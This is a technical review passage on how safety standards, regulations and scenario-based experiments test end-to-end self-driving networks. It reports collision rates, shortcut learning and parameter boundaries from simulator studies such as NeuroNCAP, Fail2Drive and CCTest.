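ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a working camera performs poorly in low sun, while its companion ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. The central concept of ISO 21448 is the triggering condition, a scenario condition that sets off a hazardous system reaction. The definition is not limited to traffic, weather or physics. A glint on a wet road is a triggering condition if it makes a network brake, and so is a cone on the verge if it makes the network swerve.

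An analyst can look for these conditions by starting with a hazardous behaviour, such as braking late for a cut-in, and asking which weakness of a sensor, algorithm or actuator could produce it and what would expose that weakness. They can also go through the conditions in which the vehicle will operate and consider how each affects each component. Accident reports, near misses and test drives suggest further candidates. Tests then establish whether a suspected condition causes the behaviour. The standard also expects manufacturers to search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has suspected, and one suitable method is to sample unlisted factors at their natural rate.

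The Japanese matrix makes the analytical part systematic, with conditions in the rows and weaknesses in the columns. It works well when engineers know the weaknesses. The limits of a lens are in its data sheet, and a separate object detector at least has a defined task and a measurable error rate. An end-to-end network has no specification of which image features make it change lanes. The backward analysis can trace the late braking to the network, but going further requires experiments on that network.

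### Weather, light and the rules of 2026

ISO 34503 provides vocabulary for the conditions in which a system can operate. The Japanese framework quotes the standard's definition of an operational domain, which includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day constraints. The standard's environmental conditions cover wind, rain, snow, airborne particles (such as fog, smoke and dust) and illumination (including the sun's position, cloud cover and artificial light). A manufacturer can use these terms to state that its system works in moderate rain by day, and a tester can sample conditions within that range.

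Such a description still doesn't fully determine the image. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association points out that the word "rain" may be enough for a human but not for an automated system, which rain affects by weakening sensor signals or reducing tyre grip. Two drives with the same rainfall and sun height can also differ in where the puddles lie and what they reflect.

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk in the scenarios relevant to its use. Regulation 157 covers systems that still need an available driver.

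The newest rules go further in this direction. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026) on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The two texts, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, are for countries with different approval systems. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, Regulation 185 takes effect on the date it specifies for every party to the underlying agreement that has neither objected nor opted out. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United States took part in the drafting and is also updating its own voluntary guidance, on which its road safety agency opened a public consultation in July.

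Neither text depends mainly on a fixed catalogue. In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, Japan's representative explains that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. The summary of the proposed technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also lists virtual, track and road testing.

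Regulation 185 contains some scenario content. According to the reports, a table in the draft lists the behaviours of animals as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists. The reports also describe a debate over whether animals should count as road users, in which some experts asked if a system would then have to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises a proposal from two weeks before the vote that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. A manufacturer whose simulator does not model glare would then have to disclose this.

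GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence authorities accept. The working group expected to restructure and refine this guidance for a session in September 2026.

| Document | Traffic parameters | Environment parameters | Object appearance and learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, Annex 3 | Speeds, distances, vehicle dimensions, sideways movement, braking | Road surface, light and weather, as optional additions | Colour and visibility of lane markings; no entry for learned components |
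| Japanese framework behind ISO 34502 | 58 vehicle combinations, plus motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians | Visibility, brightness, rain, reflections, road friction, wind | Colour, shape, material and dirt for many objects; a column for objects missing from the training data |
| ISO 21448 | No fixed list | No fixed list | Anything that sets off a hazardous reaction qualifies |
| ISO 34503 | Traffic as one of the operating conditions | Wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, illumination | Describes general conditions more than single objects |
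| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Scenarios relevant to the system's use | Conditions relevant to the system's use | Falls under the general duty to show no unreasonable risk |
| UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 | Behaviours of road users and animals | Conditions in which the manufacturer says the system can operate | Left largely to the manufacturer's safety case |

### A cone that the camera sees perfectly

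Suppose a network has learned to associate traffic cones with a lane change, as experiments have found trained networks can do with cues of this kind. Somebody leaves a cone on the verge of an open road. The light is good, the camera image of the cone is sharp, no other road user is in the way and the tyres grip well. The network changes lanes anyway and hits a car.

The Japanese framework has no obvious place for the cause of this crash. The cone did not create a perception disturbance, because nothing prevented the sensors from detecting or recognising it, and the vehicle did not lose control. The traffic part covers the other car's position, but a tester could run all 58 combinations without placing a cone on the verge. The matrix does have rows for objects installed on the road, but they describe how a system might miss such an object or mistake it for something else, not how it might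 recognise the object and then do the wrong thing.

The matrix does cover learning, with columns headed "Not in learning data" and "Similar feature", and the section on glare mentions that software may fail to match what it extracts from an image to its training data. But these entries address unfamiliar objects, and the cone causes trouble because it is familiar. When the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association models the software behind the camera, it uses classical computer vision as a representative example because it considers no single method definitive. Classical edge detection can explain why low contrast hides an edge, but not why a network has learned to change lanes near cones.

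The physical part of the framework still applies to end-to-end driving, because fog reduces contrast by the same amount whatever software receives the image. In the notation I = g(θ, ν), the framework is a good guide to g, which turns the world into images, but a much weaker guide to what a trained network does with them. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, makes the related argument that existing safety assessments fail to capture how degraded perception spreads through end-to-end systems and affects their driving decisions.

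The shortcuts that keep the catalogue manageable also become less safe. If several factors disturb a sensor by the same mechanism, the framework lets testers choose one to represent them all, provided it is severe enough. Fog could then stand in for a sandstorm that reduces contrast equally, but a network trained on thousands of foggy drives and no sandstorms may cope only with the fog. The framework also tests combinations of disturbances only where their physical effects could amplify each other, although a network might respond badly to a pair that doesn't interact physically.

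The framework also reduces the number of positions in which a large vehicle ahead can conceal others on curved roads, from nine to five. It drops one position, for example, because a car there would have to move through a nearer position, which leaves less time to react. A system that passes the harder test should therefore pass the easier one, but this inference did not always hold for the end-to-end systems that Li and colleagues tested. The framework treats intrusions from the left and right as equivalent because their geometry is the same, but a network that saw more of one than the other in training may respond to them differently.

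The framework also excludes some situations that look harmless, such as a pedestrian standing still outside the vehicle's path, because they are not critical. This is sensible for a planner that works from object positions, but the same pedestrian could be worth testing with a network that may react to a person's uniform or raised arm. The framework also leaves anticipation to manufacturers, giving the example of a lorry whose cargo looks likely to fall. Yet slowing early most helped the networks that Luo and colleagues retrained.

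The association checks whether its traffic catalogue is complete by comparing the scenarios with German, American and Japanese accident records. This is good evidence that the catalogue covers the ways people crash. However, records of human driving would not include crashes peculiar to one trained network, so even a perfect match could not rule them out.

A catalogue can include the cone once someone knows it affects the network. Its presence and distance from the lane are easy to parameterise, and it would qualify as a triggering condition under ISO 21448. Under the framework, manufacturers are also to analyse incidents after release and add previously unforeseeable events to the set that future systems must handle. Before release, the remaining way to discover the cone's effect is to experiment on the network itself by placing and removing objects that should make no difference.

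## Experiments that vary distances, widths and timing

The quantities that every catalogue lists, such as gaps, speeds and positions, are the easiest to vary in an experiment. Researchers have varied them for more than a dozen end-to-end networks and found failures in every network. They also found that one network easily handles a gap of a given width between some objects but can fail at a gap of the same width between others.

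### Stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles

Much of this evidence comes from NeuroNCAP, the simulator that renders camera images from recorded drives. Ljungbergh and colleagues modelled its tests on those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. They picked 14 drives from nuScenes, a public collection of city driving, and removed the moving traffic. Then they put back one vehicle, either stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, oncoming and drifting into that lane, or crossing from the side. If the ego vehicle keeps its speed and steering, it hits this vehicle after about four seconds. They ran each scenario 100 times, randomly varying the other vehicle's position, rotation and speed within set limits, which in effect sampled a small logical scenario.

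A run without a collision scores 5. Any other run scores 4 × (1 − vᵢ/vᵣ), with a minimum of zero, where vᵢ is the impact speed and vᵣ is what it would have been if the ego vehicle had done nothing. Halving the impact speed therefore scores 2. The collision rates are easier to interpret:

| Planner | Stationary | Oncoming | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, plan straight from the network | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
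| VAD, plan straight from the network | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD with a collision-avoidance step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD with a collision-avoidance step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule using UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule using VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The collision-avoidance step moves the planned waypoints away from places where the network predicts other objects will be. It adjusts each waypoint separately, so it sometimes steered the car into the other vehicle and sped it up just before the impact. The braking rule ignores the network's plan and brakes if the network has detected an object less than two seconds ahead and no more than two metres to either side. This can prevent a collision with a stationary vehicle but not with an oncoming one, which the car has to steer around.

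These results leave little doubt that putting one vehicle on a collision course exposes failures, but they are less informative about which positions and speeds are dangerous. UniAD's unmodified plan led to a collision in 98.4% of oncoming runs, so the random changes within that scenario type made almost no difference to whether it collided.

Ljungbergh and colleagues checked whether the rendered images caused the poor results by giving both networks rendered versions of the original drives. UniAD's detection score hardly changed (0.490 with real images, 0.489 with rendered ones), while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. In the collision scenarios, both networks usually detected the other vehicle, which is also why the braking rule worked.

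### Collisions with vehicles that the planner had detected

Researchers at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz followed this up. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, ran two newer camera-based planners, DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, on NeuroNCAP and checked whether each planner had detected the vehicle it hit. They counted a vehicle as detected if the planner's recall for it was at least 0.5 at distances of 5 to 35 metres, meaning that the detections passed to the planning head included it at least half the time. The results for DiffusionDrive, as percentages of runs, were:

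| Scenario | Detected, collision | Detected, no collision | Missed, collision | Missed, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Crossing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All runs | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive collided in 29.0% of runs and had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of those collisions. SparseDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.8% of its collisions. Raising the detection threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers DiffusionDrive's share only a little, from 97.8% to 89.3%.

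DiffusionDrive detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions, but it also detected the vehicle in 93.1% of all runs. About 93% of its collisions would therefore have involved a detected vehicle even if detection had no bearing on the outcome. The more useful figure is the 1.2% of runs in which it missed the vehicle and collided. If better detection had prevented all of these collisions, the collision rate would have fallen only from 29.0% to 27.8%.

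Even this depends on a generous criterion. A planner can miss a vehicle in nearly half of the images and still count as having detected it, no matter when the detection began. In the example of the child behind the van, a lapse of 0.2 seconds turned a safe stop into a collision, yet a planner with that lapse could easily have met the criterion. The planner's estimates of a detected vehicle's position and speed could also have been wrong.

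The table gives some support to the view that scenario parameters capture what the networks respond to. Judging from its bottom row, slightly more than half of the runs were stationary scenarios, about a quarter oncoming and a fifth crossing. With that mix, scenario type explains roughly 27% of the variance in whether DiffusionDrive collides, even without the other vehicle's exact position, rotation or speed.

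### Whether the plan used the detection

Seyam and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in planning, not perception. This assumes that the planning head received usable information about the vehicle, which a detection does not prove. Nor does a missed detection prove that the planner lacked such information. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes 10.6% to 20.7% of planner collisions to undetected objects and 71% to 85% to detected ones, but it also notes that UniAD's planner still attends to vehicles that its tracker has missed. The features can therefore carry information that is missing from the list of detections.

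In *CADET*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much SparseDrive's plans depend on each detected road user by deleting one at a time from the network's internal list and planning again. They used ordinary nuScenes drives and classed road users as relevant if they could physically matter, judging by distance from the self-driving vehicle's path, time to collision and object type. On average, removing a relevant road user changed the plan 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one. This supports using scenario parameters, since the plan depended mostly on road users that a scenario would include. In some frames, though, an irrelevant road user affected the plan as much as a relevant one.

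A network may also have the information and barely use it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans. They built pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether there was a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead. A linear classifier could detect the obstacle from the model's visual features with a score of 0.998 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, the model planned paths that ran into it. At 8 metres, most of its plans braked almost to a stop, but too late.

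Cercola and colleagues found that removing the car's recent speed history from the input changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways raised the share of written reasoning that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres. The model could produce safe plans without retraining. When the researchers used the obstacle's exact position to steer the planning process, the share of plans that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5%.

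Ego speed is a parameter in almost any logical scenario. A tester who varied ego speed and obstacle distance separately would find, without looking inside the network, that Alpamayo-1.5 responds far more to speed than to distance. This complicates the idea that parameters are less informative when a network has access to images.

But showing that planning failed does not show that parameters explain the failure. The features entering a planning head may encode a vehicle's colour or shape along with its position, so a planning error could depend on appearance. The NeuroNCAP experiments hardly vary appearance, so they would reveal little of its effect even if the network responded to it. The renderer cannot handle rain, the scenarios come from only 14 drives, and neither Ljungbergh and colleagues nor Seyam and colleagues compared different-looking vehicles on the same path.

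### Training on fifty dangerous scenes

Seyam and colleagues also tried to repair the two planners. They wanted training scenes in which each planner would fail, but rendering video for every candidate scene would have taken thousands of hours of computing. They therefore built a stand-in for each planner that needs no images. It combines an exact copy of the planning head with a small network that converts true positions, movements and lanes into the head's input features.

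An algorithm then adjusted the steering and acceleration of one added vehicle to make it collide with the stand-in's planned path. The search covered a range of approach angles and arrival times so that it would not keep finding the same crash. For each attack, the researchers tried to calculate an escape path that clears the other vehicle by at least four metres after a one-second reaction delay, and they discarded the 15% of attacks that had none. They then rendered 50 scenes for each planner and retrained only layers in its planning head on a mix of these scenes and ordinary driving.

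| Added training scenes | SparseDrive collisions | DiffusionDrive collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries after the ego vehicle drifts off course | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses not aimed at a particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scenes made for the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Scenes made for this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

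(These rates give the three scenario types equal weight, which is why DiffusionDrive starts at 37.5% here and not at 29.0%.)

Collisions fell by roughly half, although the researchers left perception untouched and chose the scenes entirely by how vehicles moved. The improvement also carried over to a different renderer, since the training videos came from a generative model and the tests used NeuroNCAP's reconstructions. This is some of the best evidence that position and motion parameters capture much of what goes wrong. It doesn't prove that position and motion caused the original failures, because a planner that learns to drive more cautiously may also avoid collisions that had other causes.

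DiffusionDrive, however, improved by only 6.7 percentage points when it trained on scenes made for SparseDrive, compared with 18.3 when it trained on scenes made for itself. The attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and sudden braking ahead. The same few parameters describe all of these attacks, but the dangerous values depend on the network. A fixed catalogue of critical values would therefore suit some planners better than others.

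The stand-ins also give a rough measure of how much can be predicted without images. Seyam and colleagues compared each stand-in's plans with the real planner's on 5,119 real nuScenes samples. When the stand-in's plan led to a collision, the real plan also did in 60% of cases for SparseDrive and 67% for DiffusionDrive, compared with 1.6% and 1.3% of all real plans. Using true positions and movements, the stand-ins predicted 57% and 54% of the real planners' collisions. Appearance may account for some of the collisions they missed, but so may the small network's imperfect imitation of the features, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

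### One measured factor at a time

Collision rates show that a planner fails, but not where its behaviour changes. To find that point, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, built on Fail2Drive's scenarios in CARLA. They varied one measured quantity at a time, such as the free width between two obstacles, and kept the rest of the scene constant. For each value, they estimated the probability that the planner attempts the passage (commitment) and the probability that it gets through without touching anything (competence).

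They fitted a logistic curve to each set of results:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βσ(x − x*)))

Here x is the measured quantity and x* is the boundary, the value at which the probability is one half. The sign σ is +1 if passing gets easier as x grows, as it does with width, and −1 if it gets harder. The steepness β measures how much the quantity matters. A passage 20 centimetres wider than the boundary gives an 88% chance of success if β is 10 per metre, but only 55% if β is 1 per metre, in which case knowing the width would help little. If all the failures lie on one side of all the successes, no curve is needed, and the boundary is the midpoint between the last failure and the first success.

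In the first test, two cars are parked on opposite sides of the road. The researchers varied the gap between them over twelve widths, from 3.64 metres down to a closed road, and ran each width with three traffic seeds. The ego vehicle's body is 1.84 metres wide. Allowing for mirrors and a safety margin, the researchers counted any gap below 2.30 metres as blocked.

TFv6, a network from the LEAD project, had a commitment boundary of 2.82 metres (95% interval 2.59 to 3.06), almost equal to its competence boundary of 2.84 metres. It tended to go only where it could get through, and it stopped in all 12 runs with a blocked road. It was somewhat overcautious, and did not attempt to pass in 8 of the 24 passable runs. For this network in this scene, a single parameter accounts for most of the outcome.

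SimLingo and the diffusion planner BridgeDrive tried to drive through at every width, even when the road was closed. BridgeDrive pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres. CARLA's driving score did not reliably penalise forcing a way through. On the blocked widths, SimLingo averaged 52.2 by doing so, while the planners that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A tester who relied on that score could vary the right parameter and still draw the wrong conclusion.

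Bulat and colleagues also tested a left turn across a stream of oncoming cars, varying the time between cars. They measured this gap from recordings of the traffic because congestion stretched some of the programmed gaps. The table compares competence boundaries across three of their tests. The expert is a rule-based privileged planner, and HiP-AD is a network that uses six cameras.

| Planner | Width between parked cars | Width between a vending machine and barriers | Gap in oncoming traffic (speed varied) |
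|---|---|---|---|
| TFv6 | 2.84 m | 2.69 m | 2.87 s (interval 1.54 to 6.61 s) |
| TransFuser++ | 2.79 m | 2.69 m | 2.58 s |
| HiP-AD | 2.51 m | 2.85 m | 2.97 s |
| BridgeDrive | 2.90 m | 2.77 m | 6.61 s (interval 4.18 to 8.19 s) |
| SimLingo | 3.38 m | 2.44 m | 5.23 s (interval 2.77 to 7.91 s) |
| Expert | 3.14 m | not run | 2.08 s |

TFv6's boundary in oncoming traffic is very uncertain. The network collided at long gaps as well as short ones, so the boundary's interval covers most of the range tested. Having only three runs per gap partly explains this, but TFv6 also had no more than three runs per width between the parked cars, where its boundary was clear.

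Having to interpret images is unlikely to be the main reason for failures in this test, because PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives true positions, needed gaps of 4.50 to 5.12 seconds across its three versions, much more than the expert. The learned planners also rarely waited. In 29 cases where the gap was too short, TFv6 waited 6 times, BridgeDrive 3 times and the other learned planners never. Even the expert waited only 13 times.

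The duration of a gap may also not fully describe the traffic. SimLingo's boundary was 5.23 seconds when the researchers varied the gap by changing the cars' speed, and 2.94 seconds when they changed the spacing between the cars. The difference could be due to chance, because 2.94 lies within the wide interval around 5.23. If it is real, it suggests that a gap of a given duration is harder to use at some speeds than at others.

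### The same width between different objects

The two width columns raise a more direct problem for parameters, because the planners rank differently in them. In the second of these tests, a vending machine stood on the left kerb and two street barriers on the right, and every planner attempted every width. SimLingo got through narrower passages than any other planner, with a boundary of 2.44 metres, but between parked cars it needed 3.38 metres, the most of any planner. HiP-AD needed the least room between parked cars of any planner that uses sensors, but the most between the machine and the barriers. A tester who used free width as the only parameter and applied SimLingo's boundary from one scene to the other would be wrong by 94 centimetres.

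The appearance of the objects may not be the cause, because the layouts differ too. The obstacles have different shapes and positions along the road, so the path through them differs even where the narrowest width is the same. A logical scenario could include these positions as parameters. The comparison shows that width alone is not enough, but it does not show what else is needed.

In another test, Bulat and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the object. They placed fourteen roadside objects, one at a time, half a metre into the lane, leaving about eight metres free. The objects included a traffic cone, a mailbox, a trampoline and a dog house. The expert, TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD passed all fourteen cleanly in every run. TFv6 refused to pass in 4 of its 42 runs, on two of three seeds for the vending machine and two of three for the plastic chair. BridgeDrive hesitated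 at the vending machine in two of three runs and passed only after the time limit.

Four refusals are a small sample, but their concentration on so few objects suggests that the object mattered. If they had fallen at random among the 42 runs, the chance of all four involving no more than two objects would be about 1%. The objects differ in size and shape as well as colour and texture, so TFv6 may be reacting to a physical dimension that a tester could list. The intrusion and the free width were the same in every run, so they could not have predicted which objects TFv6 would refuse.

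Tests with the same vending machine also give evidence that distances matter. In a separate test, it stood 0.49 to 0.68 metres into the lane and left as little as 2.32 metres free. SimLingo and the expert touched it in all 36 of their runs. With a similar intrusion but eight metres free, they passed it cleanly every time. Changing the free space around an object affected these two planners more than changing the object did. TFv6 and BridgeDrive also hit the machine in all 36 runs of the tighter test. They may have learned this from the expert's demonstrations, which both were trained on.

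In one cluttered scene, the distance that objects intruded into the lane described HiP-AD's failures well but TFv6's badly. Bulat and colleagues arranged a vending machine and two waste bins irregularly at the roadside and moved them up to 1.09 metres into the lane. TFv6 did not pass them in 20 of 36 runs. These included runs where nothing entered the lane, and it passed every time only at the deepest intrusion. The researchers suggest that TFv6 reacts to the clutter rather than the intrusion. HiP-AD had an ordinary boundary between passing and failing at 0.74 metres, while TransFuser++, SimLingo and the expert planner passed cleanly in every run.

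### The same run with a different result

Some of the variation in these experiments comes from the simulator rather than from changes to objects or distances. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same traffic seed, twice from an identical command. The runs produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. They matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine calculated different movements.

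A difference of 21.5 points between supposedly identical runs is larger than many differences between competing networks. However, the collision happened either way, so this kind of randomness does not change the result if a tester counts a run as a failure at first contact. It matters much more for scores that depend on what happens afterwards, such as whether the car gets free and completes its route.

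CARLA's simulation can also vary between runs before any collision. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) noticed in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* that CARLA sometimes produces different sensor data for the same traffic situation, so they ran every test five times. In one merging test, the five runs of a network called InterFuser received four different verdicts, ranging from waiting safely to a collision.

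### Merging and crossing at critical distances

That merging test belongs to a method called critical configuration testing, or CCTest, which uses the shortest distances at which the ego vehicle could still safely go first. Li and colleagues calculated these from measurements of how quickly each of four end-to-end systems could brake and accelerate. For a crossing, the condition is

xₐ ≥ v × T

where xₐ is the arriving car's distance from the crossing, v is its speed and T is the time the ego vehicle needs to get clear. For a merge, the arriving car's braking distance comes on top, because it ends up behind the ego vehicle. The researchers then varied xₐ around this critical value, along with the distance to a stationary vehicle further down the road.

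When InterFuser approached a merge at 4 m/s, its safety depended strongly on how far away the arriving car was. With that car 7.5 metres away and the stationary vehicle at least 40 metres beyond the merge, InterFuser pulled out too close in front of the arriving car, which ran into it in 64 of 65 runs. At 10 metres, all 65 runs were safe. Information about light or paint would not have improved the prediction in these runs.

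The same table includes runs in which the arriving car was 4.2 metres away and InterFuser should have waited. It waited in all five runs with the stationary vehicle 280 metres beyond the merge, but drove into the arriving car in all five with that vehicle 200 metres beyond. InterFuser's top speed is 5 m/s, so a stationary vehicle at either distance is irrelevant to the decision. Moving the vehicle changes the images slightly, which might explain the effect on the network, but the experiment did not test this. The distance is a listed parameter, and it reliably predicted the result. A tester who reasonably assumed that large distances are equivalent and sampled only a few could have missed the failure.

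Across the four systems, accidents and inconsistent verdicts again clustered near the transition from waiting to going, though some failures occurred at almost any distance. LMDrive, which uses a large language model, never overtook a stationary vehicle, even with nothing else on the road. At junctions with yield signs, it often turned right when its route went straight ahead, sometimes ending up on the pavement. The type of scenario predicts these failures well, but the distances within it do not. The four end-to-end systems failed about as often as four conventional modular systems in the same tests.

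Li and colleagues also ran the end-to-end systems on four benchmarks made for CARLA's leaderboard, where they drove long routes through randomly placed traffic. In CCTest, all four systems collided both when merging and when crossing a priority road. On the leaderboard routes, InterFuser, LMDrive and the network Transfuser had no collisions when merging. The leaderboard's traffic starts from random positions, so it rarely places a car at a distance that leads to a collision.

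The rankings were also misleading. Transfuser came second on all four benchmarks, even though it caused the most accidents in ordinary traffic, including 15 on one benchmark while following other vehicles. The fourth system, MILE, lost many points in collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, who crossed at a constant speed and could run into the side of the car. MILE could not always have avoided these collisions.

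But CCTest missed faults that were easy to find on the leaderboard. In its traffic-light test, the light always turned yellow just as the run began, and InterFuser and MILE appeared to handle this almost perfectly. On the leaderboard routes, MILE ran up to 1.71 red lights per kilometre. Closer inspection showed that both systems would drive through a light that was already red, so they had passed the critical test without obeying the signal. The light's initial colour is easy to list as a parameter, but CCTest used only one value for it.

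## Experiments that change objects and cues but keep the traffic situation

A network that steers around roadworks may be responding to the blocked lane, or to the cones and signs that accompanied every blocked lane in its training data. Varying the distance to the roadworks cannot separate these explanations, because the cones move with the obstacle. To separate them, a tester has to change the objects while keeping the traffic situation the same. Such tests are used to detect shortcut learning, in which a network learns a cue that accompanies the right manoeuvre in training but is not the reason that manoeuvre is right.

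### One hundred pairs of routes

Gerstenecker and colleagues designed Fail2Drive, their April 2026 CARLA benchmark, for this purpose. It has 100 pairs of routes in one large town, averaging 219 metres per route. The two routes in a pair share the same location and traffic settings. One is an ordinary CARLA route, and the other has a single targeted change, such as a deer in place of a crossing pedestrian. The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes.

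The experiment covered seven learned models, each with three seeds. Six use sensors (TCP, UniAD, Orion, HiP-AD, SimLingo and TransFuser++), while PlanT 2.0 is a privileged planner. On average, the success rate was 15 percentage points lower on the changed routes, a relative drop of 22.8%. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a drop of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% in relative terms.

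*AutoAgent0* (2026), which tests a later system on the same routes, counts timeouts, blockages and departures from the route as disqualifying, along with collisions and traffic violations. The driving score is more forgiving, so Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR) in a harmonic mean:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

SimLingo's driving score of 71.7 and success rate of 55.0 on the changed routes give a harmonic mean of 62.2. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, and it is 0 when no run succeeds, even if the car completed much of its route. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) tested a network that had a driving score of 68.5 on routes with a wall across the road but succeeded on only 20% of them, which gives a harmonic mean of 31.

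Most of the changed routes are solvable. A rule-based privileged planner succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the changed ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, so this is not evidence that rules generalise better than learning. Bulat and colleagues object to testing solvability with such a planner because it hit their vending machine in every run, although there was room to pass. Their objection applies only to routes where the planner fails, which are few here.

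### Losses in the four categories

Gerstenecker and colleagues group the classes by the response they require. The losses below are relative drops in the harmonic mean, averaged over the four models that scored above 70 on the ordinary routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0.

| Category | Examples of the change | Correct response | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A completely blocked road; pedestrians walking in the lane | Stop and wait, or follow slowly | 53.6% |
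| Steering | Unfamiliar obstacles; a parked car at an odd angle; roadworks with pieces missing | Steer around the obstacle | 33.6% |
| Braking | An animal instead of a pedestrian; a stop sign with snow or stickers on it | Brake or give way | 7.2% |
| Robustness | Roadworks outside the lane; a crowd on the pavement; a printed picture of a child | Drive on normally | 4.4% |

Restricting the comparison to these four models is sensible because percentage changes mean little when a model rarely succeeds on the original routes. For example, UniAD's score in the steering category rose by 84% on the changed routes, but only from about 7 to 13.

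The samples for individual classes are small. Zhong and colleagues' results by class suggest that most classes have five pairs, which gives 15 runs per model on each side. SimLingo hit pedestrians walking in its lane in 87% of runs, presumably 13 of 15. A difference of one or two runs in such a class could easily be due to chance.

### Blocked roads and walls

The largest performance drops are the least informative about cues. In three of the four behaviour classes, the ordinary route has no obstacle or pedestrian, so the experiment compares driving along an open road with stopping for something that blocks it. The same drop could occur because the network had learned a misleading cue or because its training never included stopping and waiting on a blocked road.

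On the completely blocked routes, trucks, vans or hay bales fill the road, and the network has to wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. The harmonic mean fell by 26.7% for TransFuser++ and by 69.5% for PlanT 2.0. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed, so better detection would not have helped.

The wall caused the largest drop, with all the analysed models falling from around 100 to 0. In four of the five cases, the wall shows a large picture of a road. In one run, SimLingo adjusted its path to the pictured road and identified a vehicle in the picture. But the pictures cannot explain all the failures, because the fifth wall is plain brick and no model succeeded there either. PlanT 2.0 also failed, although it receives no images. In another run, SimLingo tried to change lanes around the wall, so it had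 evidently responded to an obstacle. Replacing each picture with brick at the same location would measure the picture's own effect, but the pairs only compare a wall with no wall.

Zhong and colleagues provide evidence that much of the problem was a missing behaviour. They let SimLingo drive in CARLA, collected the situations in which it was heading for a failure, and retrained it on an expert planner's corrections. They also replaced its language model, which made little difference in preliminary tests. The roughly 51,000 new samples contained none of Fail2Drive's scenarios and no completely blocked road. The retrained network still succeeded on 80% of the completely blocked routes, and its harmonic mean in the behaviour category was 62.0, compared with 31.2 for the original. The network appears to have learned to slow down for whatever is in its path.

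SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.50 to 19.68 when a small group of pedestrians walked ahead of it in the lane. The network slowed down, but its text output often described a car or cyclist that was not there, and it hit the pedestrians when they paused. It had learned to follow slow vehicles but could not fully apply this to people on foot.

### Roadworks with pieces missing

The steering category is better evidence about cues, because something still blocks the lane and the car still has to go around it. For one class in this category, Gerstenecker and colleagues removed or replaced individual pieces of CARLA's standard roadworks. Removing the main warning sign reduced TransFuser++'s harmonic mean from 33.15 to 0. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones instead. Removing them but keeping the sign reduced its harmonic mean from 100 to 0.

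PlanT 2.0's result is more striking because the model went from passing every time to never passing. TransFuser++ had less room to get worse, since its harmonic mean was only 33.15 even with the sign present. A successful run has a driving score of about 100, so neither the average driving score nor the harmonic mean can be much below the success rate. TransFuser++ therefore succeeded in no more than about a third of those runs. Both results come from a few routes at most.

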